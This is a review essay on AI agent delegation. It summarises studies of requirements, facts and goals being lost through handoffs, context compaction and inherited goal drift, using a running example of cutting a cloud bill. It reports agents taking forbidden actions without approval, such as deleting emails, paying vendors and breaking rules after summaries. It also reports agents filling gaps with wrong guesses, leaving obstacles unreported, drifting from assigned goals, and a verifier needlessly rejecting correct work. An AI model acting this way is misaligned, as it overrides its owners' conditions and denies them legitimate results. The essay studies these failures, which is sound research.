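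Besides changing the wording, these repairs updated status fields that the executor could read and, when they restored the fallback, replaced the recommended action. The results show that executors follow a clearly labelled field, but not whether an ordinary sentence, such as the owner's "ask before changing anything customers would notice", would have worked as well.

Sun and colleagues also left the 64 handoffs damaged and asked the executor to check for authorisation before acting. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%. A good outcome is therefore weak evidence that a requirement survived the handoff. In the cloud bill example, a careful delegate might ask the owner before changing the website even if it had been told not to bother. The assignment would still be wrong, and the next agent to read it might be less careful.

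### Can it happen, or does it usually happen?

The experiment shows that a requirement can weaken when a task is handed on, and that several ordinary-looking pressures can cause this. The rates in the table don't estimate how often delegation goes wrong. Ownership deferral, for example, means passing an unresolved approval to somebody else, so the 76.7% measures how reliably a requirement weakens once a writer does that, not how often an orchestrator would do it unprompted.

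The forbidden-action rates also depend on the executor's instructions. Sun and colleagues told the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative and said that caveats don't block an action, so once the handoff had turned a requirement into a caveat, an executor that ignored it was following instructions. An executor with more freedom might have asked a question, which would lower the rate of forbidden actions but leave the deactivation rate the same.

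The term "multihop" also overstates what was tested. In those conditions, one model wrote out an imagined sequence of stages and the final handoff in a single response, so no message passed through several agents. The compression experiment used summaries with one to four simulated stages, but their format varied, and those with three and four stages also said that everyone had agreed to deliver. The rate of forbidden actions was zero with one stage, 54.2% with two, 83.3% with three and 79.2% with four, but we can't tell how much of the increase came from the extra stages.

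The tasks were synthetic, with a short list of possible actions and no real files or customers. The average over the six configurations also depends heavily on which ones were chosen, because models differed widely. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4-mini never took a forbidden action, while DeepSeek V4 Pro with its reasoning mode on took one in 58.3% of episodes.

The scoring of the handoffs is better supported. It relied partly on the handoff writer's judgments of its own text, which is a weakness, so Sun and colleagues had five other models judge 240 handoffs without telling them which condition each came from. By majority vote, the judges marked as deactivated 90% of the weakened or partly repaired handoffs and under 2% of those meant to preserve the requirement. They agreed with the original scoring 93% of the time on whether a requirement still had force, but only 65% of the time on whether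 its owner was still identified.

### Requirements in ordinary handoffs

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often requirements fail to reach delegates intact when nobody deliberately pressures the orchestrator. It gave teams of agents 600 invented office tasks. One task was to check a queue of vendor payments and prepare a batch, but pay nothing until the user approved. The payment tool was available throughout, so a delegate could break the rule just by finishing the job. A model then judged whether the delegates had received the condition intact.

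For four of the five models, the condition arrived weakened or not at all in about 1% to 7% of tasks, averaged over eight ways of arranging the team. For the fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was 44.7%. Every task stated the condition explicitly, so unclear instructions can't explain the difference. Almost all of Sol's losses happened at the first handoff, when the lead agent restated the task.

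Despite this, teams made up only of Sol took a forbidden action in at most 1.5% of tasks under any arrangement. By contrast, Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Plus, in teams with three levels of supervisors, lost the condition in only 1.3% of tasks but broke it in 33.5%. The judge missed about one loss in six when Xu and colleagues compared it with human labels. That is far too few to explain the gap, so most of the delegates that broke the condition must have received it.

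This fits poorly with the idea that requirements fail because handoffs damage them. Working alone on the same tasks, Qwen3.7 Plus took a forbidden action only 0.2% of the time, so delegation did make forbidden actions more common, but mostly without weakening the wording of the requirements. Perhaps a delegate that reads "nothing before approval" treats its supervisor's assignment as the approval. Xu and colleagues didn't test this explanation. If it's right, even an exact copy of the owner's condition could fail unless it also made clear whose approval counts.

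Losing a condition from the instructions still matters when the delegate reading them is less careful. Xu and colleagues put Sol in charge of delegates that ran the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano. In teams with supervisors, these delegates took forbidden actions in 24.9% of tasks on average, compared with 9.4% when Nano was in charge of the same kind of delegates. Sol's teams had lost the condition about half the time and Nano's in under 2% of tasks, while both finished nearly all of the work.

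Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a condition much like the software owner's in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and told it "don't act until I tell you to". When the conversation grew too long, a model replaced it with a summary and the agent continued from there, in effect handing the task to itself. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before the summary. Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the condition at all. After the summary, the agent deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the condition.

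Repeating the condition right after the summary reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In the session that Wang, Zhang and colleagues print, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out, so repeating the condition would leave the agent with two conflicting instructions.

Asking a model to preserve conditions, which looked like the most promising remedy in the message chains, gave mixed results here. A summary prompt aimed at constraints kept more of them, but fewer than 40% in long chat histories. A small separate model that read each user message and copied any constraints into a list kept 90%. The chat histories were an unusually hard test, because Wang, Zhang and colleagues built each one by joining about 128 separate conversations on similar topics and put the constraint at the start. A summariser might have treated it as applying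 only to the first conversation, although its wording covered the whole session. But in 126 programming tasks where the constraints were part of the original request, no summariser kept more than 28.6% of them.

A requirement can also fail with its wording intact if the fact that triggers it is lost. In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) gave every agent a bank's complete rules for checking customers and varied how the agents divided the work. In some cases, an important fact, such as a company's hidden owner, had to cross two handoffs. In those cases, a team with an orchestrator and delegates running Qwen2.5-32B lost 22 of the 26 facts it had found, while one running GPT-4.1-mini lost 1 of 18. The numbers are small, the models are old, and only 8 of the 596 main runs fully complied with the rules and finished the task, so the results mainly show how much the loss depends on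 the model.

The cloud bill example has the same weakness. A delegate may know that it must never touch the backups and still delete them because nobody told it that the snapshots are the backups. Losing a fact can also make agents too strict. In some of Li and Wang's cases, the missing fact would have cleared the customer, and without it the team referred a harmless case for investigation.

### Are requirements lost like hedges?

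In the message chains, hedges were among the first details lost. Requirements resemble hedges in that both qualify something else and a summary reads well without them. Wang, Goyal and colleagues included both in their scenarios. Under the 25-word limit, hedges scored 0.48 for survival with GPT-5-mini, while explicit bans on disclosing something scored 0.87. With DeepSeek-R1-32B, the scores were 0.38 and 0.68. These figures are rough because the scenarios contained only 14 hedges and 24 bans, but they suggest that models preserve bans better than hedges, though not well enough to rely on.

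What a softened requirement turns into also matters. Wang, Goyal and colleagues gave a model sensitive information with rules of increasing strength and counted how often it disclosed the information, out of 48 attempts:

| Rule in the handoff | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 38 |
| "Use discretion" | 35 | 24 |
| "Please consider not disclosing" it | 6 | 5 |
| It is confidential | 2 | 2 |
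| "Do not disclose" it | 2 | 2 |

Polite wording barely weakened the rule's protection, but vague wording removed most of it. If the same holds for other kinds of rule, "please leave the backups alone" would protect the owner almost as well as "never touch the backups", but "be careful with stored data" would hardly help. The approval condition is harder to soften safely, since even a firm "avoid" leaves out the requirement to ask.

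In the sweetener chains, hedging moved toward an attractor from both sides. Nobody has yet looked for the same effect in requirements. The experiments by Sun et al. and Xu et al. began every task with a firm requirement, so they could detect weakening but not a pull toward some usual level of strictness. If there is such a pull, handoffs should also turn casual preferences into rules. For example, if an owner mentions that it would be nice to keep the old test server, delegates might refuse to switch it off.

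## Do agents fill gaps in a task with their own expectations?

If delegation works like a transmission chain, an orchestrator should leave typical tasks almost unchanged and shift unusual ones toward what it expects. The shift should be largest where the request leaves something out. In the fish equation, λ would be zero for a participant who never saw the fish, so they would produce the width they expected.

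### Old facts and new facts

In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this. They measured how well models look up simple facts, alone and through delegates. Each request covered one kind of fact: the release years of five books, the ages at which Nobel laureates won a prize, the growth rates of four economies, or the launch years of four products.

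Every set of questions came in two versions, one using facts from before the models' knowledge cutoff (the date their training data ends) and the other using facts from 2025 and 2026, after the cutoff. A model may well know a popular novel from 2016, but for one from 2026 it has only the few words of the title to work from.

The four models, all from 2025, were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B. Each worked in four set-ups:

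- **No tools.** The model answers from memory.
- **Single agent.** The model can search the web and open pages.
- **Forced delegation.** An orchestrator without web access must send each question to a delegate that has it.
- **Optional delegation.** The orchestrator may answer a question itself if it knows the answer.

The delegate was always another copy of the same model, and the orchestrator saw only its final answer. These are the average accuracies across models and kinds of fact:

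| Set-up | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Single agents did almost as well on the new facts as on the old ones, so the new facts weren't much harder to find. With forced delegation, agents did as well as single agents on the old facts but much worse on the new ones.

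The averages combine very different results, though. On new growth rates, GPT-5 scored 0.89 alone and 0.35 with forced delegation. This one combination of model and kind of fact, out of 16, accounts for more than a third of the gap between the two set-ups after the cutoff. But Qwen gained up to 25 percentage points from forced delegation on new products.

### How a book became a film

*The Calamity Club* is a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett. GPT-5, acting as orchestrator, instructed its delegate to find the release year of "the most notable film or short film" with that title. The delegate's searches turned up the book three times, but it guessed 1913, and the orchestrator returned that as the final answer.

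Another 2026 novel, *The Night We Met* by Abby Jimenez, shares its title with a song by Lord Huron. The orchestrator asked its delegate about the song instead of the novel, so the user got the wrong answer even though the delegate correctly reported 2015 for the song.

In both cases the orchestrator was filling a gap. The example request in *Lost in Delegation*, for "the release year for each of the following", lists the titles without mentioning that they are books. "Release year" is also more natural for a film or a song than for a novel. The wording may have led the models to the wrong kind of work, and a request for publication years might have caused far fewer of these mistakes.

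Stojanovska and colleagues used another model to find details that the orchestrators had added, then checked whether those details were correct. GPT-5 added a type of work, such as "novel" or "film", to as many as 98% of its assignments about old books. The next table gives the percentage of added types that were correct. For single agents, it covers the first web search about each book.

| Model | Alone, old books | Alone, new books | Forced delegation, old books | Forced delegation, new books |
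|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 63% | 93% | 6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 58% | 28% | 58% | 21% |
| Qwen3-30B | 82% | none added | 69% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 0% | 64% | 0% |

These percentages are shares of the details added, so the 6% doesn't mean that 94% of GPT-5's assignments were wrong. It still got 60% of the new books right when it was forced to delegate. Authors' names followed a similar pattern. When GPT-5 added an author to an assignment, the name was correct 95% of the time for old books and never for new ones. It added authors much less often for new books, which suggests some ability to detect gaps in its information, but it kept guessing at other details.

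Single agents also made unsupported additions. Every type that Claude added to its first searches for new books was wrong, but it still got 90% of those books right when working alone. A single agent that searches for a film and finds a novel can change its next search, because it can see its assumption and the results. A delegate receives the assumption as part of its assignment and can't tell that the user never mentioned a film.

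Orchestrators added more details than single agents did, but part of that difference may come from the set-up. A web search needs only a few keywords, whereas the orchestrators had instructions to make each assignment "self-contained". That instruction helps a reader who has no other context, but it also encourages the writer to fill in whatever seems to be missing. Stojanovska and colleagues didn't test how the orchestrators would behave without that instruction.

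### Losses on the way back

The wrong additions explain only part of the fall in accuracy. GPT-5 did worst on growth rate requests, which leave little to misread because they already name the country and the year.

In one example, an orchestrator told its delegate to get a growth rate from the World Bank's website, which blocked automated access. The delegate didn't mention this in its answer, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that were blocked in the same way. When a website blocked a page, single agents still got about 73% of the affected items right, compared with 54% under forced delegation. Limits on tool use may have contributed to the gap. A delegate could run only two searches and open three pages per assignment, while a single agent with five books to look up could divide ten searches and fifteen pages among them as it liked.

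Asking delegates to report blocked pages raised GPT-5's accuracy on new growth rates under forced delegation from 0.35 to 0.44, still only half its accuracy when working alone. The same request lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 0.73 to 0.64. Either unreported blocked pages caused only a small part of GPT-5's drop in accuracy when delegating, or an orchestrator that is told about a blocked page often still can't get the answer.

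Expectations can also distort a task when results return to the orchestrator. One delegate correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the orchestrator recalled 2022, and its reasoning concluded, "Subagent is wrong." Such challenges were rare, affecting only 0.3% of correct answers about old facts and 0.2% about new ones. Much more often, orchestrators sent the same question out again after a correct answer (6.4% of the time for old facts and 8.8% for new ones). That wastes work, but it looks more like uncertainty than insistence on their own answers.

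When delegation was optional, the orchestrator answered 21% of items from memory instead of delegating. gpt-oss-120b gave the wrong year and author for *The Room on Rue Amélie* from memory, but found the right year when it had to delegate.

The only other remedy Stojanovska and colleagues tried was an instruction not to repeat searches. It made almost no difference. The share of repeated searches fell from 19.4% to 17.7% for Qwen and rose from 4.4% to 6.6% for GPT-5. They did not test an instruction telling orchestrators to stop adding assumptions, so their experiment doesn't show whether one would work.

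### How well the prediction holds

The details added to the book requests fit the prediction. For titles familiar to the models, the additions were mostly correct and did little harm. For unfamiliar titles, the assignments shifted toward familiar films and songs.

The accuracy figures are less clear. Models could answer about half of the old questions from memory, so a delegate with a garbled assignment might still have recognised the book and given the right year. Equal scores before the cutoff therefore don't prove that the assignments arrived intact. The experiment also covers only one handoff, so it can't show whether a longer chain would settle on an attractor. And because the orchestrator and delegate were the same model, the delegate was probably inclined to accept the orchestrator's guesses. A delegate running a different model might have questioned them or added a wrong guess of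 its own.

A better test would remove a detail from a request and see whether the model puts the same detail back. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) did this with three research agents, which search the literature and write long answers. The study took complete questions and removed limits such as the time, place or population, replaced technical terms with general words, or dropped preferences about the answer. This tests the first handoff in a delegation chain, from the person to the agent.

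Two medical examples show the prediction working in opposite directions. One question was about an inhaled drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, the agent wrote mostly about bleeding from the lungs, and its score against the original question fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The other question was about methotrexate, a drug that suppresses the immune system, as a treatment for "moderate-to-severe" eczema. Without those words, the agent added them back and kept a perfect score. Presumably its sources and training link methotrexate with severe eczema much more strongly than they link the inhaled drug with tonsils.

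Wen and colleagues picked these examples to show the contrast, so we can't infer from them how often each outcome occurs. On one set of questions, removing all three kinds of detail lowered the agents' average scores by 60% to 65%. No agent can reliably guess what a person left out, so some of that drop is unavoidable, and the agents' search terms are more informative than their scores. With details missing, fewer terms came from the user's question, and in most comparisons more came from no visible source, which suggests that the models were supplying them from their training. The citations supported the claims about as well as before, so checking the sources wouldn't have revealed that the agent had answered a different question.

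### Do users see it happen?

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched for complaints about delegation in 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. They used a model to identify 4,367 posts that described an agent carrying out a task in a way the user hadn't expected. Some posts described several failures. The researchers sorted all 6,623 failures into 23 categories.

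None of the categories is gap-filling as such. Three come close:

| Category | What the agent does | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope expansion | Takes on work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Under-escalation | Takes a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Planning failure | Plans something other than what the user wanted | 1.8% |

One user complained that an agent's plan included building a new email service when the project already had one. The agent seems to have relied on its expectations about typical projects over the facts of this one, although it would have made the same mistake if it hadn't read the files. The posts describe what agents did, but that is rarely enough to work out why they did it.

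The percentages don't measure how often these things happen, either. People choose what to post, and they are more likely to write about a deleted folder than about a sensible guess. The communities were largely about programming, and two of them supplied more than half of the posts. The model that sorted the posts also missed about a third of the failures that human readers found in a test sample.

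Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users, whom they recruited through channels inside and outside their own institution and screened for how often they delegate. Almost half were software engineers and about a third were researchers. Each person read about five kinds of failure and reported which they had experienced. The rankings of failures on Reddit and in the survey were almost uncorrelated (0.03), though only 14 to 17 people rated each kind.

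The survey also shows why a lot of gap-filling could go unreported. Only about half of the participants could describe a specific failure before they saw examples. They also expected more serious failures to be harder to notice, and they rated under-escalation as both serious and hard to spot. Users may never complain about a wrong assumption in a polished report because they don't realise the agent made it.

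So behaviour that looks like gap-filling occurs in ordinary use, but we can't determine from this study how common it is. Because the study covers what people see when they delegate to an agent, it is also hard to distinguish a mistake in a handoff between agents from one the first agent made alone.

### When a delegate should fill a gap

Stojanovska and colleagues argue against banning assumptions entirely. In one of their runs, the orchestrator added that Kristen Ashley wrote the book *Sebring*. The user hadn't mentioned her, but the addition was correct and helped the delegate find the right book.

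The owner of the software company needs that kind of help too. The instruction to cut the cloud bill by about 15% leaves many things open, and a delegate should treat them differently:

- **Which disks are unused?** The delegate can find out from the usage records. Asking the owner would waste time, and the owner may not know.
- **Do snapshots count as backups?** The company's records might settle this. If they don't, the delegate should assume that the answer is yes. A wrong assumption in that direction costs a little money, while a wrong assumption in the other direction could destroy the only copy of a customer's data.
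- **May the company sign a one-year contract in return for a discount?** This is common advice for cutting a cloud bill, and it might achieve the whole 15%. But the owner may be planning to change providers, and nothing in the cloud account would reveal that. The delegate should ask.

The third case is the most dangerous because the expected answer is so reasonable. A model trained on a thousand guides to cutting cloud costs will have been given this advice many times, but none of those guides was about this company. Whether the delegate can check an answer and what happens if it is wrong matter more than how common the answer is.

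In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how programming agents handle vague instructions. They gave the agents 69 kinds of maintenance job, such as deleting old files or undoing a software release, and varied the wording. When the instruction named the exact target, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were correct and stayed within bounds. With a vague reference such as "the old one", which could match several objects, the rate fell to 8.6%. Vagueness about what to do was less harmful, lowering the rate from 50.9% to 29.4%, because an agent can often work out the action once it knows the target.

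Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would affect shared or live systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). They ran without human approval steps, and two of the three models were small, so these rates may not apply to stronger models or closer supervision. Even so, an agent that considered the harm a wrong guess could do should have shown a bigger difference.

A missing restriction is harder for agents to notice than a missing goal. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed different parts of 48 tasks and ran them with five models in four agent programs. Without a clear goal, agents finished only 13.8% of runs, partly because they stopped to ask. Without the restrictions, they finished 77.5%, about the same as with full instructions, but they obeyed the missing restrictions in only 4.7% of runs, down from 98.7%.

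An agent can't fairly be blamed for breaking a rule nobody gave it, and the tasks deliberately included tools that broke the rules. But the result matters for delegation, because an orchestrator can lose a rule that the owner stated. A delegate might use its own expectations to restore "moderate-to-severe" to a question about methotrexate, but it is much less likely to restore "never touch the backups" to a list of storage savings, and it has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

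When an agent notices a gap it can't fill safely, asking usually does little harm. In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, people rated the severity of unnecessary questions at 1.93 out of 5 on average, among the lowest of any failure. Yet the research agents that Wen and colleagues tested seldom asked anything. The highest rate was 18%, for GPT-5.4 on questions with all three kinds of detail removed. Training can change how agents handle gaps: the agent in *CLEAT* (2026) learned to ask for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions, and it correctly decided whether to ask 84% of the time across vague and complete ones.

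An agent can also go ahead and state its assumptions. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on everyday tasks and found that most GPT and Claude models do this, while Qwen's and Google's models more often fill gaps silently. In the paper's example, a traveller who relies on public transport books a room before discovering that the agent's plan requires a car.

Stating an assumption helps only if someone who can recognize it as wrong reads it. In most of Wen and colleagues' comparisons, answers with stated assumptions had lost more quality than answers in which the agent noticed no gap, perhaps because the gaps agents notice are the serious ones. In the cloud bill example, a delegate might report that it had treated old snapshots as disposable. The orchestrator reads that report first, and if it runs the same model, it may well have made the same assumption.

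## Does seeing the original goal prevent drift?

In the fish experiment, each participant weighed the last version against an expectation and never saw the original. A delegate can often read the original request as well, which adds a third term to the equation. The extension below is only an illustration, not something researchers have fitted to AI agents:

expected xₙ₊₁ = a·xₙ + b·x₀ + (1 − a − b)μ₀

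Here x₀ is the original, a is the weight on the last version, and b is the weight on the original. The remaining weight goes to the expected value, μ₀. If b is zero, this is the earlier equation with a in place of λ.

The average stops moving once the next version equals the last one. Calling that value x* and solving for it gives

x* = [b·x₀ + (1 − a − b)μ₀] / (1 − a)

With a = 0.8 and b = 0, x* equals μ₀, so the chain goes all the way to the expectation. With a and b both at 0.4, x* is two-thirds original and one-third expectation. Both chains put 20% of the weight on the expectation at every step. For a fish that starts at 5.66 cm when people expect 3.66 cm, the averages are:

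| Reproductions | Last version only (a = 0.8, b = 0) | Original also visible (a = b = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.66 cm | 5.66 cm |
| 1 | 5.26 cm | 5.26 cm |
| 2 | 4.94 cm | 5.10 cm |
| 5 | 4.32 cm | 5.00 cm |
| 20 | 3.68 cm | 4.99 cm |

Access to the original limits drift but doesn't eliminate it. It also makes no difference to the first copy, because the first participant already has the original. In delegation, that participant is the orchestrator, so showing delegates the original goal can't stop the orchestrator from misreading it.

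The resting point depends only on how much weight the original gets compared with the expectation. The weight on the last version, a, determines how quickly the task approaches that point, since each step leaves a fraction a of the remaining distance. An agent that takes over a badly drifted task should therefore recover, but perhaps slowly. If a is 0.9, about 35% of the distance would remain after ten steps.

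The equation fits the owner's 15% target better than it fits a prohibition such as "never touch the backups", because a prohibition can't settle a third of the way toward another value. The equation also takes b as given. A system can show a delegate the original, but the delegate may still give it very little weight.

### How delegates get the original

The simplest method is to include the person's words in every assignment. In *AOrchestra* (2026), an orchestrator creates delegates as it needs them, and each delegate's prompt has one field for its own task and another headed "Original Question (for reference)". The prompt also includes an instruction to focus on the delegate's own task, presumably to keep it from trying to answer the whole question.

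In *Harness as a Language* (2026), the orchestrator is told to give the delegate the "full verbatim text" of the original instructions, followed by the next steps. It also passes on the work history in a wrapper that displays only the last part, and the delegate can open the rest if necessary. A template field is safer than asking a model to copy the instructions, because the model might paraphrase.

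Files can also carry the original instructions. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a delegate that starts with a fresh context still loads the project's CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions, unless the developer turns this off. If the owner of the software company writes the rule about backups in that file, it reaches the delegates even when the orchestrator doesn't pass it on. Delegates can also keep memory files between conversations. Anthropic loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the main memory file at the start, so a delegate would have to look up a rule further down. *Context Engineering 2.0* (2025) describes other systems in which agents communicate indirectly through stored memory. In those systems too, an agent has to look up any rule that isn't loaded automatically.

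A fork gets the most context, because it receives a copy of the whole conversation. Fork mode is now on by default in interactive Claude Code sessions. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends forks for continuing the current line of reasoning and fresh delegates for independent judgement. A fork sees the owner's exact words, but also everything the orchestrator has concluded since. In the equation, a fork can raise both *a* and *b*.

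Choosing a delegate by name doesn't send it the user's message. In Claude Code, typing @ and a delegate's name makes sure that the delegate runs, but the message still goes to the main agent, which writes the delegate's assignment.

### Why developers withhold context

Some systems deliberately withhold the original problem from delegates. In *Hermes* (2026), a delegate sees neither that problem nor the history of the agent that assigned its task, and it sends back a compact report. This keeps the delegating agent's context small enough for several rounds of delegation.

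Extra context costs money and can make the work worse. In Anthropic's tests, teams of agents typically used three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, partly because several agents had to hold the same context. Anthropic also warns about "context pollution", in which material left over from one part of a job interferes with a model's work on the next. In its example, a customer-support agent diagnosing a technical fault looks up an order, which adds more than 2,000 tokens of order history to its context. The diagnosis needs only 50 to 100 of those tokens, and a delegate can read the history and return just that part.

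A delegate that checks finished work needs the requirements and the result, but Anthropic argues that it doesn't need the history of how another agent produced that result. Reading the whole history might also make the check less independent, because the delegate could pick up the first agent's mistaken assumptions.

These are good reasons to withhold search results, logs and old reasoning, but much weaker reasons to withhold a short request. Giving even a hundred delegates a copy of the owner's instruction would cost very little. A long specification is harder to justify copying in full, since most of it may be irrelevant to any one delegate, but an orchestrator that selects the relevant parts can also leave out something the delegate needs.

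### Drift with the goal in plain view

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested agents that could see their goal throughout. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund. Its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a model's context, gave it the goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. The available stocks forced a choice between the two.

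In one set-up, the agent traded for 30 simulated quarters while news articles and emails argued for the other goal. None directly told the agent to change its goal. Arike and colleagues compared the share of its budget that the agent put into suitable stocks with the share in a run without pressure. If the share was 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the drift score was 0.2.

When the prompt simply stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 for profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 for low emissions. A prompt that called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal" greatly reduced drift. So the goal, equally visible under both prompts, had more influence when the prompt stated its priority.

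In another set-up, the agent had to pursue a temporary goal, such as making money until the fund reached a certain size, and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always directed its new investments correctly, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, though in the hardest conditions it failed to sell a few old holdings.

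The other models also had more trouble undoing earlier actions than choosing new ones. In the cloud bill example, an agent with this problem would turn on an expensive monitoring service to find waste, find it, and leave the service running.

To find out why this happens, Arike and colleagues then replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Drift mostly fell well below its earlier level, so distance from the goal wasn't the main cause. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random sentences, drift grew with the number of replies. This suggests that agents treat their past behaviour as a pattern to continue. But most of the supporting correlations weren't statistically significant, and all four models are now obsolete.

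### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

If agents continue the pattern they see, a new agent might continue one that another agent started. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the same simulation with newer models, mostly from 2025. When the newer models worked from the start with profit as their goal, they all kept to that goal for 30 quarters, apart from minor fluctuations. GPT-4o mini, an older model, still drifted.

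The researchers then took a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had each newer model continue it for ten more quarters. The original goal was still in the system prompt, and the pressure continued. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. Versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering usually identified the correct goal but didn't fully act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

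The illustrative equation allows for slow recovery, so ten quarters may have been too short for some models to recover. It doesn't explain why others moved further from the goal, unless the continuing messages against it count as an additional push.

In a harder version, newer models took over after GPT-4o mini had spent 32 quarters on a temporary goal of low emissions and another ten failing to return to profit. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten quarters. Most of the others understood the goal but applied it only to new decisions, putting new money into profitable stocks while keeping the environmental ones they had inherited.

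A model's own history can have the same effect. Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 quarters without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models and the reasoning version of Claude switched. It isn't clear whether the models that didn't switch failed to detect the new goal or detected it and kept to their earlier course.

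Some of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt explicitly required the whole budget, including stocks the fund already held, to serve the goal. A model's general tendency to obey the system prompt was a poor predictor of whether it would drift. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any other non-GPT model, yet it inherited drift easily.

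Drift also depended on the task. Menon and colleagues built a second simulation in which agents had to put insured patients first in a hospital queue, despite messages in favor of treating the sickest first. Of the models that took over from GPT-4o mini under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B kept a notable amount of drift. Sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund, and an agent can correct the order without selling anything.

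The main takeover test used a single drifted run, with ten variations in how it continued, so the ranking of models is uncertain. The finding matters most for forks and for agents that replace one another mid-job, because they receive a long history of earlier actions along with the goal. A fresh delegate given a short assignment and the owner's exact words has much less behavior to copy. Menon and colleagues didn't test whether a short summary of the drifted run would do less harm than the full history.

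### When part of the task takes over

An agent can also follow its assignment faithfully and still work against the overall goal. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) describe goal drift as what happens when a temporary subgoal dominates the task it was meant to serve. In one of their examples, an agent's first search identifies the actress it needs to answer a question, but the agent then makes three more searches about the same film instead of moving on.

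In their example with several agents, a verifier keeps rejecting answers that already satisfy the request. Each rejection starts another round of revision, which can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The verifier gives more weight to its own job, letting only reliable answers through, than to finishing the task. In the cloud bill example, a delegate assigned to protect the backups might refuse every deletion because any disk could conceivably hold one, so the bill wouldn't fall.

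This can happen without any requirement disappearing, so comparing the assignment with the original wouldn't reveal it. Each agent may have an accurate description of its part, but the balance between the parts goes wrong, and somebody has to judge that balance as the work proceeds.

Shen and colleagues added a steering agent that sees both the overall goal and the work so far, and can intervene when the work appears to have gone off course. Without training, it raised a single search agent's score by only 1.84 points on average across seven sets of questions. After training on which interventions improved the final result, it raised the score by 6.66 points, intervening about once per task. In a team with five roles, the untrained version made the results worse, while the trained version improved them by 5.34 points.

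Seeing the goal therefore did little to help a supervisor that couldn't detect when the work had departed from it. The gains don't measure how much drift there was, though, because a second model's useful suggestions could raise scores even when the first model hasn't drifted.

### An agent that hands the task to itself

Even without delegating, an agent can lose sight of the original goal through compaction, which means continuing from a summary when its history grows too long. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), agents may compact their history even before they run out of space, because a model's reasoning tends to get worse as the text grows. Anything the summary omits no longer reaches the model unless the agent finds it again elsewhere.

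The agent then forms a serial reproduction chain by itself, like the people in the fish experiment who received their own reproductions back. If the summary also replaces the original request, b falls to zero.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tests whether models still follow a rule after their context is compacted. In each of nine tasks, the model was given a rule early on, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked to do something that would break it. Seven models did each task three times under each condition. They never broke the rule when it was in full view. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of episodes, compared with 47% who took the forbidden action when no rule had been stated.

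Violation rates ranged from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. But GLM's advantage came from the summaries it wrote. GLM broke the rule in 53% of episodes when it acted on DeepSeek's summaries, while DeepSeek broke it in 13% when it acted on GLM's. Chen also edited summaries directly. GLM broke the rule in 60% of episodes when the summary omitted the rule, and in none when Chen put it back.

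Across tasks, models seem to return to their priors: when a summary drops a rule, the model does what it would have done without it. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules peculiar to an organisation, such as writing emails only in English, but by only 6 points for rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. By this reasoning, "never touch the backups" might partly survive, because models already have some caution about destroying data. The owner's wish to approve visible changes would be less likely to survive, because models are less inclined to seek that approval by default.

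When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%. Repetition also increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds. Chen deliberately used tight limits and asked for what the rule prohibited, so these failure rates are higher than ordinary use would produce.

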